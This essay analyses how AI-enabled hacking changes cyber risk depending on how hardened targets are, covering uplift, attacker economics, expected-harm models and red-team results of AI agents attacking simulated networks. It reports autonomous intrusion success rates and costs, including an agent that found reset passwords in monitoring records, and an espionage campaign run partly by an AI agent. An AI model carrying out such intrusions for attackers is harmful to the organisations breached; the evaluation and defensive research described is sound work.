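# Why marginal AI cyber risk depends on how hardened real targets are

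## Marginal risk, hardening and the kinds of target

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a computer program that lets an outsider read, alter or destroy data that should be out of reach. Finding a new one in serious software used to take a specialist weeks or months, but AI systems now find them in bulk. In *Bugmageddon?*, Hendrix and Faler (2026) date the change to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. By 13 November, the year's count of publicly disclosed flaws had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025.

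People use AI systems both to repair software and to break into it. Anyone estimating the danger has to work out how much attackers gain, including how much more harm would follow, and to whom, if an AI system could find flaws at a tenth of the cost.

There is no reason to expect the answer to be ten times. An attack has stages: choosing a target, finding a way in, taking control, getting hold of the money or the data, staying out of sight. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main danger lies in AI cutting the cost of whichever stages used to hold attackers back. Some invented numbers show why the stage matters. Suppose a break-in takes 100 hours, 20 of them spent finding a flaw. Make that part ten times cheaper and the job still takes 82 hours. If finding the flaw took 90 of the 100 hours, the job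 drops to 19. An attacker who already holds a stolen password saves nothing. (The sum leaves out attacks that nobody used to attempt because they cost too much, and those may matter more than any saving.)

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more an attacker can achieve with AI than without it. Marginal risk is the expected harm that an AI capability adds beyond what would have occurred anyway.

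Uplift and marginal harm can differ a great deal. Suppose a gang was going to take a hospital's records using a stolen password, but now does it through a flaw that an AI system found. The gang has a new ability, so there is uplift, but the hospital loses the same records, so the marginal harm is zero. If the new tool leads the gang to pick a different hospital, the harm moves to another victim but doesn't increase. A small amount of uplift could still add a lot of harm if it reaches thousands of petty fraudsters who would otherwise have given up.

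What attackers could do "anyway" also depends on the baseline chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several that an AI company might use: human performance, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. The same model may add a lot of risk compared with the tools of 2023 and almost none compared with what a competitor released last month. Williams and colleagues worry that when companies rely on the competitor baseline, a series of increases in risk, each small enough to accept, can add up to a large increase that nobody approved.

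### Three forms of uplift

AI can enable more people to carry out attacks, let each attacker launch more of them, and make attacks succeed against targets that previously withstood them. These effects harm different victims, so it helps to distinguish them, although the categories vary slightly across the literature.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine the number of attackers and the number of attempts into a single ratio, which they call volume uplift:

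$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{AI}} \times N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{baseline}} \times N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>attempts</sub> is the number of attempts per attacker per year. If AI doubles the number of attackers and each of them tries three times as often, volume uplift is six. Murray and colleagues also define efficacy uplift, the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it. This measure can mislead because it averages over weak and strong targets. If success against weak targets rises from 20 to 40 per cent while success against strong ones stays at 1 per cent, and most attacks go to weak targets, the average success rate nearly doubles. They therefore separately describe target uplift, the ability to go after larger, richer and better-defended victims, but give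 no formula for it. OpenAI's "High" risk level partly concerns target uplift, since Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes it as tied to attacks on well-defended systems.

Murray and colleagues' models showed no clear sign of target uplift for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or steal them and demand payment. With AI, more attackers targeted small firms and succeeded more often, while the number targeting large firms hardly changed. For attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure, more attackers tried large targets, but successes rose more against small ones. I would not rely on any of these results. Murray and colleagues call them "illustrative", and most of the estimates came from a language model playing the part of several experts. In the one scenario that human experts also estimated, the humans expected a far larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times as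 large.

An experiment by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, provides some direct evidence on uplift. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people were given a set of hacking exercises, and a random half of them could use AI. On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder exercises, with or without AI. Most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI helps people get started more than it helps them against difficult targets. However, the participants used models from 2025, which refused at least some requests from half of the people who had access.

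### What hardening consists of

Hardening means everything that makes a target costlier to compromise. It has at least four parts:

- code quality: how few exploitable mistakes the software contains, which depends heavily on who has reviewed it
- configuration and credentials: whether the owner has set the software up safely, and how hard it is to log in as someone else
- patching speed: how soon the owner installs a fix (a patch) once one exists
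- monitoring and response: whether anyone notices an intruder, and what they do next

An organisation can be well hardened in one respect and poorly hardened in another. An imaginary haulage company with sixty employees might run its mail server on software that experts have examined for twenty years and that updates itself overnight, but use the company's name as the administrator's password. An AI system that found a new flaw in the mail software every week would add little to this company's risk, since attackers could already get in more easily by guessing the password. The risk would rise much more if an AI system led a thousand more people to attempt attacks.

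If the company then chooses a strong password, the unchanged flaws in its mail software begin to matter, because they are now the easiest remaining way in. The same AI capability therefore poses a different marginal risk to the same firm before and after the password change.

This is why a single hardening score is a poor guide. Code, configuration and patching each close off ways in, but an attacker needs only one to be open, so a system with a high average score can still be breached. Monitoring helps later, by detecting attackers who have already got in. A company with the same weak password as the haulage company, but with a security team working overnight, might remove the intruder within an hour, while the haulage company finds out only when its invoices stop arriving. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* describes a similar separation in the US standards agency NIST's Cybersecurity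 Framework, where protecting a system, detecting an attack, responding to it and recovering from it are distinct functions.

Faster patching is not always better. Outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and others in the week before Hendrix and Faler wrote. Hendrix and Faler took these outages as a hint that hurried patching was breaking things. An owner who waits a few days to test a fix may be acting sensibly, even though the system stays open to attack during that time.

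### Where the code comes from

A dependency is software written by others that a program needs in order to run. For example, a programmer building an online shop uses ready-made packages to shrink photographs and encrypt card numbers instead of writing that code. Packages have dependencies too. If the photograph package relies on a second package to read colour information, the second is a transitive dependency of the shop, meaning one that another dependency pulled in. A flaw in the second package can still be a flaw in the shop, even though the programmer didn't choose that package and quite possibly nobody at the shop has heard of it.

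Much of this code is open source, so anyone may read and reuse it. An open-source project's maintainer accepts changes to the code and publishes its releases. Some maintainers have an employer and a team, and others work unpaid in the evenings, but all have limited time. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) describes how the maintainer of curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data, changed the project's rules in October 2026 after a wave of reports of flaws, many from researchers using AI. The project now handles minor and moderate flaws in public, where more people can help, and keeps the private channel for serious ones.

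A flaw that attackers use before any fix is available is called a zero-day. Once someone discloses a flaw publicly, it is a known vulnerability and usually has a CVE identifier (the letters CVE, a year and a serial number) so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. A fix often comes out with the disclosure, but it protects only the systems whose owners install it.

Which part of hardening matters depends on whether an attack uses a known vulnerability or a zero-day. Quick patching is an excellent defence against known vulnerabilities, but it doesn't stop zero-days, so the owner has to rely on safe configuration, monitoring, or software that had few flaws to begin with. An AI system that helps people attack old, published flaws therefore mostly threatens owners who are slow to patch, while one that discovers new flaws also threatens those who patch quickly.

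### Between neglected and audited

A neglected dependency is one that people still use although it gets little or no active maintenance, review or funding. Audited infrastructure is widely used software or systems that skilled people repeatedly review and test. Most code fits neither definition. A package may have a diligent maintainer who answers every message within a day, but no outsider has ever examined it for security. A famous, well-funded project may include code, written fifteen years ago to support a forgotten file format, that nobody now on the project has read. "Neglected" and "audited" are better treated as ends of a range, since parts of the same program can fall at different points along it.

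The range applies to code, not to organisations. CSIS names free and open-source software, small and medium-sized businesses, and the ageing control systems of water and electricity utilities as fragile parts of the American system. Small businesses and utilities are possible victims, while open-source software is a component that even the best-defended organisations in the world use. A bank with a round-the-clock security team still runs thousands of packages that its own staff did not write. Even wealthy organisations cannot fix the problem quickly. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

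Still, a neglected package is less dangerous inside a bank than in a dentist's booking system, because the bank may have isolated it from anything valuable and may be monitoring it. Sorting victims by code quality alone would group the bank with the dentist, so a useful estimate has to sort them into target classes, which are groups with similar hardening, value and exposure.

### What the evidence can measure

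The hacking ability that AI models show in tests carries over only partly to real targets. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, including Mythos Preview, beat that trend. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that results from exercises in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to settings where the attacker cannot see it.

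Searches of real code and counts of CVEs show that flaws are present, but they also reflect how hard people are looking. In *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), Microsoft's monthly batch of flaws grows from an average of about 100 before June to 1,415 in October. Most of those flaws had presumably been in the code for years, and the increase came from more searching rather than worse programming. Publishing flaws along with fixes makes owners who patch safer but, at least for a while, puts owners who don't patch at greater risk.

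Exposure covers only which systems run the flawed code and whether an attacker can reach them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now requires federal agencies to consider this before deciding how urgently to patch. KIberblick lists the four questions in CISA's June 2026 directive: whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days to patch. A survey of exposed systems can show how many are open to attack, but not how many attackers are active.

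That requires records of attacks, and the available counts disagree. Disclosed flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, while additions to CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose 37 per cent, according to figures from the security group Cisco Talos in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Google put the growth in exploitation at almost 100 per cent, according to Woollacott (2026), *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The security firm VulnCheck, cited by KIberblick, found that attackers had used about 1.4 per cent of the year's flaws, 1,363 in all, and that the share was holding steady. If the share is steady and the total has doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, which is closer to Google's figure than to CISA's. The 37 per cent figure alone is therefore not enough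 to conclude that attackers have made little use of the surge in discoveries.

Even an agreed count would not show how much of the growth is due to AI. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 saw AI in just 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. But investigators can count only the AI use they notice, and an attacker who used a model to prepare may leave no trace of having done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a rise in recorded attacks may simply reflect better detection.

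Data on losses come closest to measuring harm, but they are incomplete because victims hide attacks to protect their reputations and attackers say little about their failures. Murray and colleagues found that there is rarely data on how often each step of an attack succeeds for different types of attacker and defender. Those data are needed to weight uplift by target.

None of these measures marginal harm directly, because that would require comparing the world as it is with the same world without the AI capability. The experiment by Aguirre and colleagues compared results with and without AI, but on exercises with no victims. Loss records cover real victims, but they can't show how much of the harm would have happened without AI. That leaves modelling, and GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published models explain how AI's hacking abilities would turn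 into harm. The paper does estimate marginal damage for one kind of attack. It supposes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to build the rare kind of exploit a destructive worm needs, and draws on historical cases and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters.

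## The economics of choosing targets

Most people who choose weak passwords and put off software updates go a whole year without having an account hijacked. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, tried to explain why. About two billion people used the internet at the time, and the majority ignored most security advice. Yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5 per cent. That share should have been far higher if every user had faced an attacker looking for the easiest way in.

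But there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Someone who wants money attacks people in bulk and has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit is

$$U = (1-s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i G_i - C(N)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that person *i* falls for the attack, *G<sub>i</sub>* is what the attacker then gains, *C*(*N*) is the cost of reaching all *N* people, and *s* is the chance that a bank or other provider stops the fraud. The attacker can't tell beforehand who the easy victims are, so has to pay to try everyone.

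Careless bank customers are safe as long as few others are careless in the same way. Florêncio and Herley give the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. They suppose that 1 per cent of customers do this, and that a program could discover the dog's name for 1 per cent and the bank username for 1 per cent, which leaves one account in a million open. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they have to share the money from the same accounts. When each account holds $100, each attacker makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

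Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that attacks requiring work on each victim are profitable only if the attacker can identify good victims cheaply. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker must succeed in one of every 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible feature that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Herley writes that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

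Cheaper attempts weaken this protection. If AI cut the cost of each attempt by 90%, one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would need to be only 50 times as common. An AI system that read public records might also find better features.

### When small targets become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to the choice of software. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw, and its value to a criminal is

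$$\text{value} = (\text{profit per exploit} \times \text{number affected}) - \text{cost of finding and building it}$$

In the first term, profit means profit per affected user. Much of the cost of an attack doesn't depend on the number of users, because an attacker has to understand a program before finding flaws in it. An application with 10,000 users is therefore cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper.

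Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker earns $2 from each affected user. Exploiting an application with 10 million users costs $1 million and yields a profit of $19 million. Exploiting one with 10,000 users costs $30,000 but brings in only $20,000, so attackers have no financial reason to do it. If AI cuts both costs by 90 per cent, profit on the larger application rises by less than 5 per cent, to $19.9 million, while the smaller one goes from a $10,000 loss to a $17,000 profit.

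A skilled criminal with one free month would still attack the popular application, because $17,000 is a poor alternative to $19.9 million. The small application is worth attacking only if doing so takes very little of that person's time, so the argument depends on AI replacing skilled labour rather than just speeding it up. Carlini and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that attackers can exchange time for money, which they admit is a simplification.

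Another reason they expected attackers to turn to little-used software was that, in May 2025, language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular programs. That reason has weakened, since the surge in Microsoft's monthly fixes suggests that searching popular software has become easier too. But exploits for the best-protected products still seem scarce. According to the blog post *Failure got cheap*, the exploit broker Crowdfense pays up to $7 million for a complete set of exploits that takes over an iPhone, and $3 million for one against the Chrome browser. These prices reflect demand as well as the cost of production.

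AI can also raise the profit from each victim. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional tool found just over 300 for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost roughly $60 to $100. They estimated that the extra expense is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Their search for flaws in little-used browser extensions probably cost more than the flaws were worth, but they expected falling prices to change that.

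Making break-ins easier does not make the other steps of a cybercrime easier. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", who accept stolen money and send it on in a way that nobody can reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits password theft, and stealing passwords faster doesn't increase that supply. Competition also reduces the gains. *Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* compares cybercrime to unregulated fishing, where newcomers keep arriving until the average return is poor. Ransomware avoids part of the mule problem because the victim sends the payment, and criminals already have plenty of tools for running the extortion.

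### Companies that relied on being ignored

Florêncio and Herley wrote about consumers. Companies usually have more to steal and are easier to find, but Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, think many have survived for the same reason. They describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, understaff their security teams and install fixes late. "Leading-edge" organisations, such as Google, take the danger seriously and can change their defences quickly.

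Many businesses lack basic security measures. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year. Some of the businesses without these measures are just slow, but others may have judged, correctly until now, that no attacker would bother with them.

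Murphy and Stone expect that judgement to fail. AI agents can do work that used to need a skilled person at every step, and people with little training can attempt attacks. Investigators may also find it harder to identify attackers whose code shows fewer personal habits, which would make arrest less of a deterrent. This last effect is the least certain, since Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods too.

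Murphy and Stone argue that companies shouldn't wait until attackers take an interest to spend money on security, because there will not be enough specialists to hire if many companies are attacked at once, and because repairing old systems takes years. Their main example is the credit agency Equifax. An audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching years before the 2017 breach that exposed the records of about 148 million Americans, and the company had not acted on the audit's recommendations. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that one case does not establish a trend.

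Murphy and Stone's evidence that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited attacks is also indirect. They infer it from there being far more vulnerable companies than trained attackers. Attackers may instead be holding back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint is harder to coordinate among more attackers, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said afterwards that it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

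### Expected harm by target class

Profit helps determine how often criminals attack, but it is a poor measure of harm. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, by Murphy and Stone's account, while victims paid only about $250,000. An estimate of harm therefore has to use the victims' losses. Expected harm per year is the sum over target classes

$$H = \sum_c n_c\, a_c\, p_c\, L_c$$

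where *n* is the number of targets in a class, *a* the number of attempts per target per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* the loss per success. If AI changes *a* and *p* from their old values (marked 0) to new ones (marked 1), the change in expected successes per target is

$$a_1p_1 - a_0p_0 = (a_1-a_0)\,p_0 + a_1\,(p_1-p_0)$$

The first term is the effect of more attempts, and the second is the effect of a higher success rate. Multiplying each term by *n* and *L* gives that effect in money.

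In an invented example, a soft class contains 100,000 small firms, each of which would lose $50,000 in a successful attack. AI raises attempts from 0.01 to 0.03 per firm per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.5 to 0.6. A hard class contains 100 well-defended organisations, each of which would lose $500 million. Each faces one serious attempt a year with or without AI, but AI raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.003.

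| Invented class | Harm before | Harm after | Added by more attempts | Added by better success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soft | $25m | $90m | $50m | $15m |
| Hard | $50m | $150m | $0 | $100m |

In the soft class, successful attacks rise from 500 to 1,800 a year, mostly because attackers make more attempts. Half of the attempts already succeeded, so the success rate could at most double, while the number of attempts had no such limit. In the hard class, the increase comes mostly from a higher success rate, because attackers were already trying and the rate had a lot of room to rise.

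The split depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Of the $15 million credited to better success in the soft class, $10 million arises only because attempts and success rose together, so it could equally be credited to the increase in attempts.

The hard class adds more harm here, $100 million against $65 million, but only because each success causes such large losses. AI adds 0.2 expected successes a year in the hard class, so the added harm exceeds the soft class's only if each success costs more than $325 million. The ranking would also reverse if AI raised the hard class's chance of success to 0.002 instead of 0.003, because the added harm would then be $50 million.

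Nobody could measure that difference from a few years of records. With these figures, the hard class has about a 61 per cent chance of going five years without a breach if there is no AI, and about a 22 per cent chance with AI. Five years without a breach would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made no difference. In the soft class, 1,300 extra victims would appear in the first year's records if they reported the attacks.

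### Complications

The sum treats each class separately, but attackers can move between them. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 extra attempts on the soft class come from people who would otherwise have attacked similar firms in another country, with a 0.5 chance of success and the same loss per success. Those firms avoid $25 million in losses, so AI's marginal harm is $40 million rather than $65 million. Florêncio and Herley illustrate how attackers avoid unnecessary trouble with the case of European bank cards, where researchers had found a way around the PIN but thieves had little need for it because European shops also accepted American cards without that protection. Attackers can also move to harder targets if AI makes large companies cheap enough to attack.

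States spying on a rival or preparing sabotage don't need to make a profit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi et al., 2015) separates "dedicated" attackers, who aim at a particular system and may develop new attacks for it, from "general" ones. The profit models cover only general attackers. Carlini and colleagues deliberately leave states out, arguing that states already have the resources they need and that the AI models of early 2025 were unlikely to help them much. If that still held, *p* would barely change for state attacks on the hard class, and most of the invented $100 million could disappear. But it may no longer hold. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which an AI agent carried out major stages of the attacks. This doesn't prove that the spies achieved more than they would have without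 AI.

Many organisations can also suffer losses at once, because they run the same components. Suppose the soft class suffers no isolated attacks, but once every ten years a flaw in a shared package lets attackers into 18,000 firms. Expected harm is still $90 million a year, but the year of the attack costs $900 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, since thousands of firms would be competing for the same repair specialists. The sum gives the right average only if *L* includes that extra cost.

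A flaw in a shared component can also affect more than one class of target. Murphy and Stone cite Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts internet connections. Operators of web servers could upgrade quickly, but owners of industrial control systems and firewalls had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Some manufacturers had gone out of business and never released a fix.

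The loss per success, *L*, may also change. Choi models companies that give more capable AI systems wider access to their data and more authority to act before they have adequate controls. An intruder who takes over such a system can do more damage, so *L* rises even if attackers gain nothing. Choi assumes this effect rather than measuring it, and it disappears where a company limits each AI system to the access it needs. Because the effect comes from the victim's own use of AI, an estimate of uplift to attackers should leave it out.

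### Weakest links and growing investment

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave the classic example of a weakest link in 1983. Islanders each build a stretch of sea wall, and the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Hal Varian, another economist, later applied the idea to computer systems. Adding participants makes a system less reliable when reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, but more reliable when it depends on everyone's combined effort.

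An attacker can compromise a program through a flaw in any one of its dependencies. If a program uses 500 packages, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no usable flaw, the chance that all 500 are clean is only about 61 per cent. Real programs do somewhat better, because an attacker can't reach every flaw. Spending more on reviewing the most secure package barely improves these odds.

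For a crowd of internet users, Florêncio and Herley think combined effort is the better description. Attacking one person individually costs far more than that person's share of a mass attack:

$$C(1) \gg \frac{C(N)}{N}$$

An AI system that could research each victim for a few cents would narrow this gap. Attackers could then look for each person's weakest point, and careless people would lose the protection they get from everyone else's care. Carlini and colleagues similarly predict attacks that are tailored to the victim and also reach huge numbers of people.

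Defenders can use AI too, and the effect of both sides spending more is not obvious. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study it with a simple model of zero-days. A system contains *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. Any flaw the defender finds is useless to the attacker. If each side's finds are random and independent, and neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold

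$$E[S] = A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker expects 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when both find all ten. At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides tend to find different flaws. Later the defender has found so many that few are left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' effort, so AI could favour attackers first and defenders later. Their model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but in practice defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them. If AI tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts, because the defender already knows about more of the flaws the attacker finds. The Cloud Security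 Alliance, an industry body, is more pessimistic. Its paper *Core Collapse* treats the attacker's advantage as structural and the speed of repair as critical.

Murphy and Stone object that many defenders don't invest. Under the formula, if the defender still finds only one flaw in ten while the attacker's finds rise from one to ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9 and doesn't fall later. Garfinkel and Dafoe's mathematics allows for this case, so the objection is to the assumption that both sides' effort grows together.

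The objection applies more strongly to software that firms wrote themselves than to popular products. Garfinkel and Dafoe's "defender" includes everyone with an interest in fixing a system, so a small firm running a popular product benefits from searches that its supplier pays for. The firm still has to install the fix, a step they take for granted. Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge organisations will gain in this way as suppliers use AI to repair their products. But many of these organisations also run programs that they wrote themselves years ago, which no supplier is searching.

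## Tests of AI systems against weak and defended targets

The expected harm sum uses a separate value of *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for each target class. Controlled tests are the most direct way to estimate *p*, because researchers can test the same AI system against networks with different defences and count the computers it takes over.

Many of these tests use a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attack and defence. Results on two ranges from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) show how quickly models have improved. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven steps.

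AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate network, the oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8, each with a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Raising the budget to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. The person running the model needed no skill to do this and only had to pay for the extra tokens.

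In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 then finished them in two of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model, including these two, had finished the industrial range by then. That is weak evidence that industrial equipment is hard to attack, because Mythos Preview got stuck among the office computers before reaching the industrial part.

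AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. At that price, a model that succeeded in two of ten attempts would cost about $425 per success. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the same attack.

But these two ranges are easy targets. They have no active defenders, they lack the defensive tools that companies often have, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could break into well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

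### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers gave it stronger security controls and deliberately planted no route in. GPT-6 Astra still broke in on every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

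The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that blocks suspicious activity on each computer). The models started with a connection to the network but no password. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed earlier models on the weakly defended network.

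Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real network of the same design. No security team or AI system responded to alerts, and the computers lacked the latest patches. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials because the feature did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers, so the runs tested the inner defences more than the outer ones.

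Other differences made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines that build up in a real company. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, but it is unclear whether this made the attack easier or harder.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can succeed reliably on this network. If the attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate below 78 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding every time, since 0.78<sup>12</sup> is about 0.05. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because all 12 attempts faced the same design and the same router mistake. Testing a second hardened network would add much more information than a thirteenth attempt on this one.

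### Adding a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a network while another defended it. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

The two most realistic networks came from a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. One simulated a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The attacker gained full control of these numbers of computers:

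| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 of 13 in 4h 11m | 6 of 13 in 12h 9m | 11 of 13 in 4h 45m |
| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 in about 48h, over five sessions | 0 of 15 in 6h 53m | 0 of 15 in 4h 39m |

At the technology company, the attacker still beat Opus 4.6 by taking over the system that controls every user's account. The defender had changed the passwords across the network but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, where the attacker found records of the new ones.

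The fall from 11 computers to 6 is weak evidence that the defense helped. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the undefended attack twice, and the other run also ended with 6 computers, partly because some workstations crashed. The delay is better evidence, though it comes from only one defended run. That run lasted 12 hours, while both undefended runs lasted between four and just over five.

The comparison for the second network needs a similar correction. The attacker took 16 computers over five undefended sessions, but only 3 in the first, which lasted about four hours, and 8 in the second, which lasted 11 hours. The defended run lasted under seven hours, so it should be compared with a figure between 3 and 8. The attacker took no computers in that run, which is still a clear improvement.

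The defender may not have been what stopped the attacker in both cases. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls, and the attacker still made no progress. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure mainly to hardening that was already in place, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Presumably the same measures were there when the undefended attacks succeeded, so luck and the shorter session may also have helped.

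They also tried simpler networks, in one-hour sessions. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 markers planted on a small network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. Guarding a single computer made little difference: the attacker still captured 4 of 6 and between 18 and 21 of 30. Guarding every computer reduced both totals to zero, for as little as $1.31 in model fees. On the larger network, however, the defenders did this by blocking connections so broadly that nobody, including legitimate users, could reach the servers.

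The defender had large advantages in the two realistic exercises, starting 30 minutes early with a map of the network and all the administrators' passwords. These conditions are realistic for a company with an alert security team, but the trailing-edge firms that Murphy and Stone describe may have no accurate map of their own systems. The attacker, Opus 4.6, was also much weaker than today's best models and had never finished even The Last Ones. A defender based on a newer model would be stronger too, and these experiments cannot show which side would gain more.

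In the undefended attack on the technology company, every step relied on default or reused passwords and on ordinary administrative tools. The attacker used no software flaws, so fully patched software would have made no difference.

### Hints, decoys and security settings

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and on eight simulated company networks. Of the 156 computers in those networks, 113 were dead ends. Some networks had antivirus software, traps for intruders, or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

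The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, succeeded on 16.1 per cent of the web flaws and 31.7 per cent of the network tasks. With detailed hints, the figures rose to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. The hints gave the location and type of each web flaw, and the layout and specific weaknesses of the networks.

Such hints resemble what attackers learn when someone publishes a flaw. They roughly doubled success on the web applications, which suggests that GPT-5.5 often failed because it never found the flaw, not because it could not exploit it. This fits another result from Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 found 35 per cent of the flaws two interactions from an application's starting page but only 11 per cent of those six away. An owner who leaves a published flaw unpatched is no longer protected by the difficulty of finding it.

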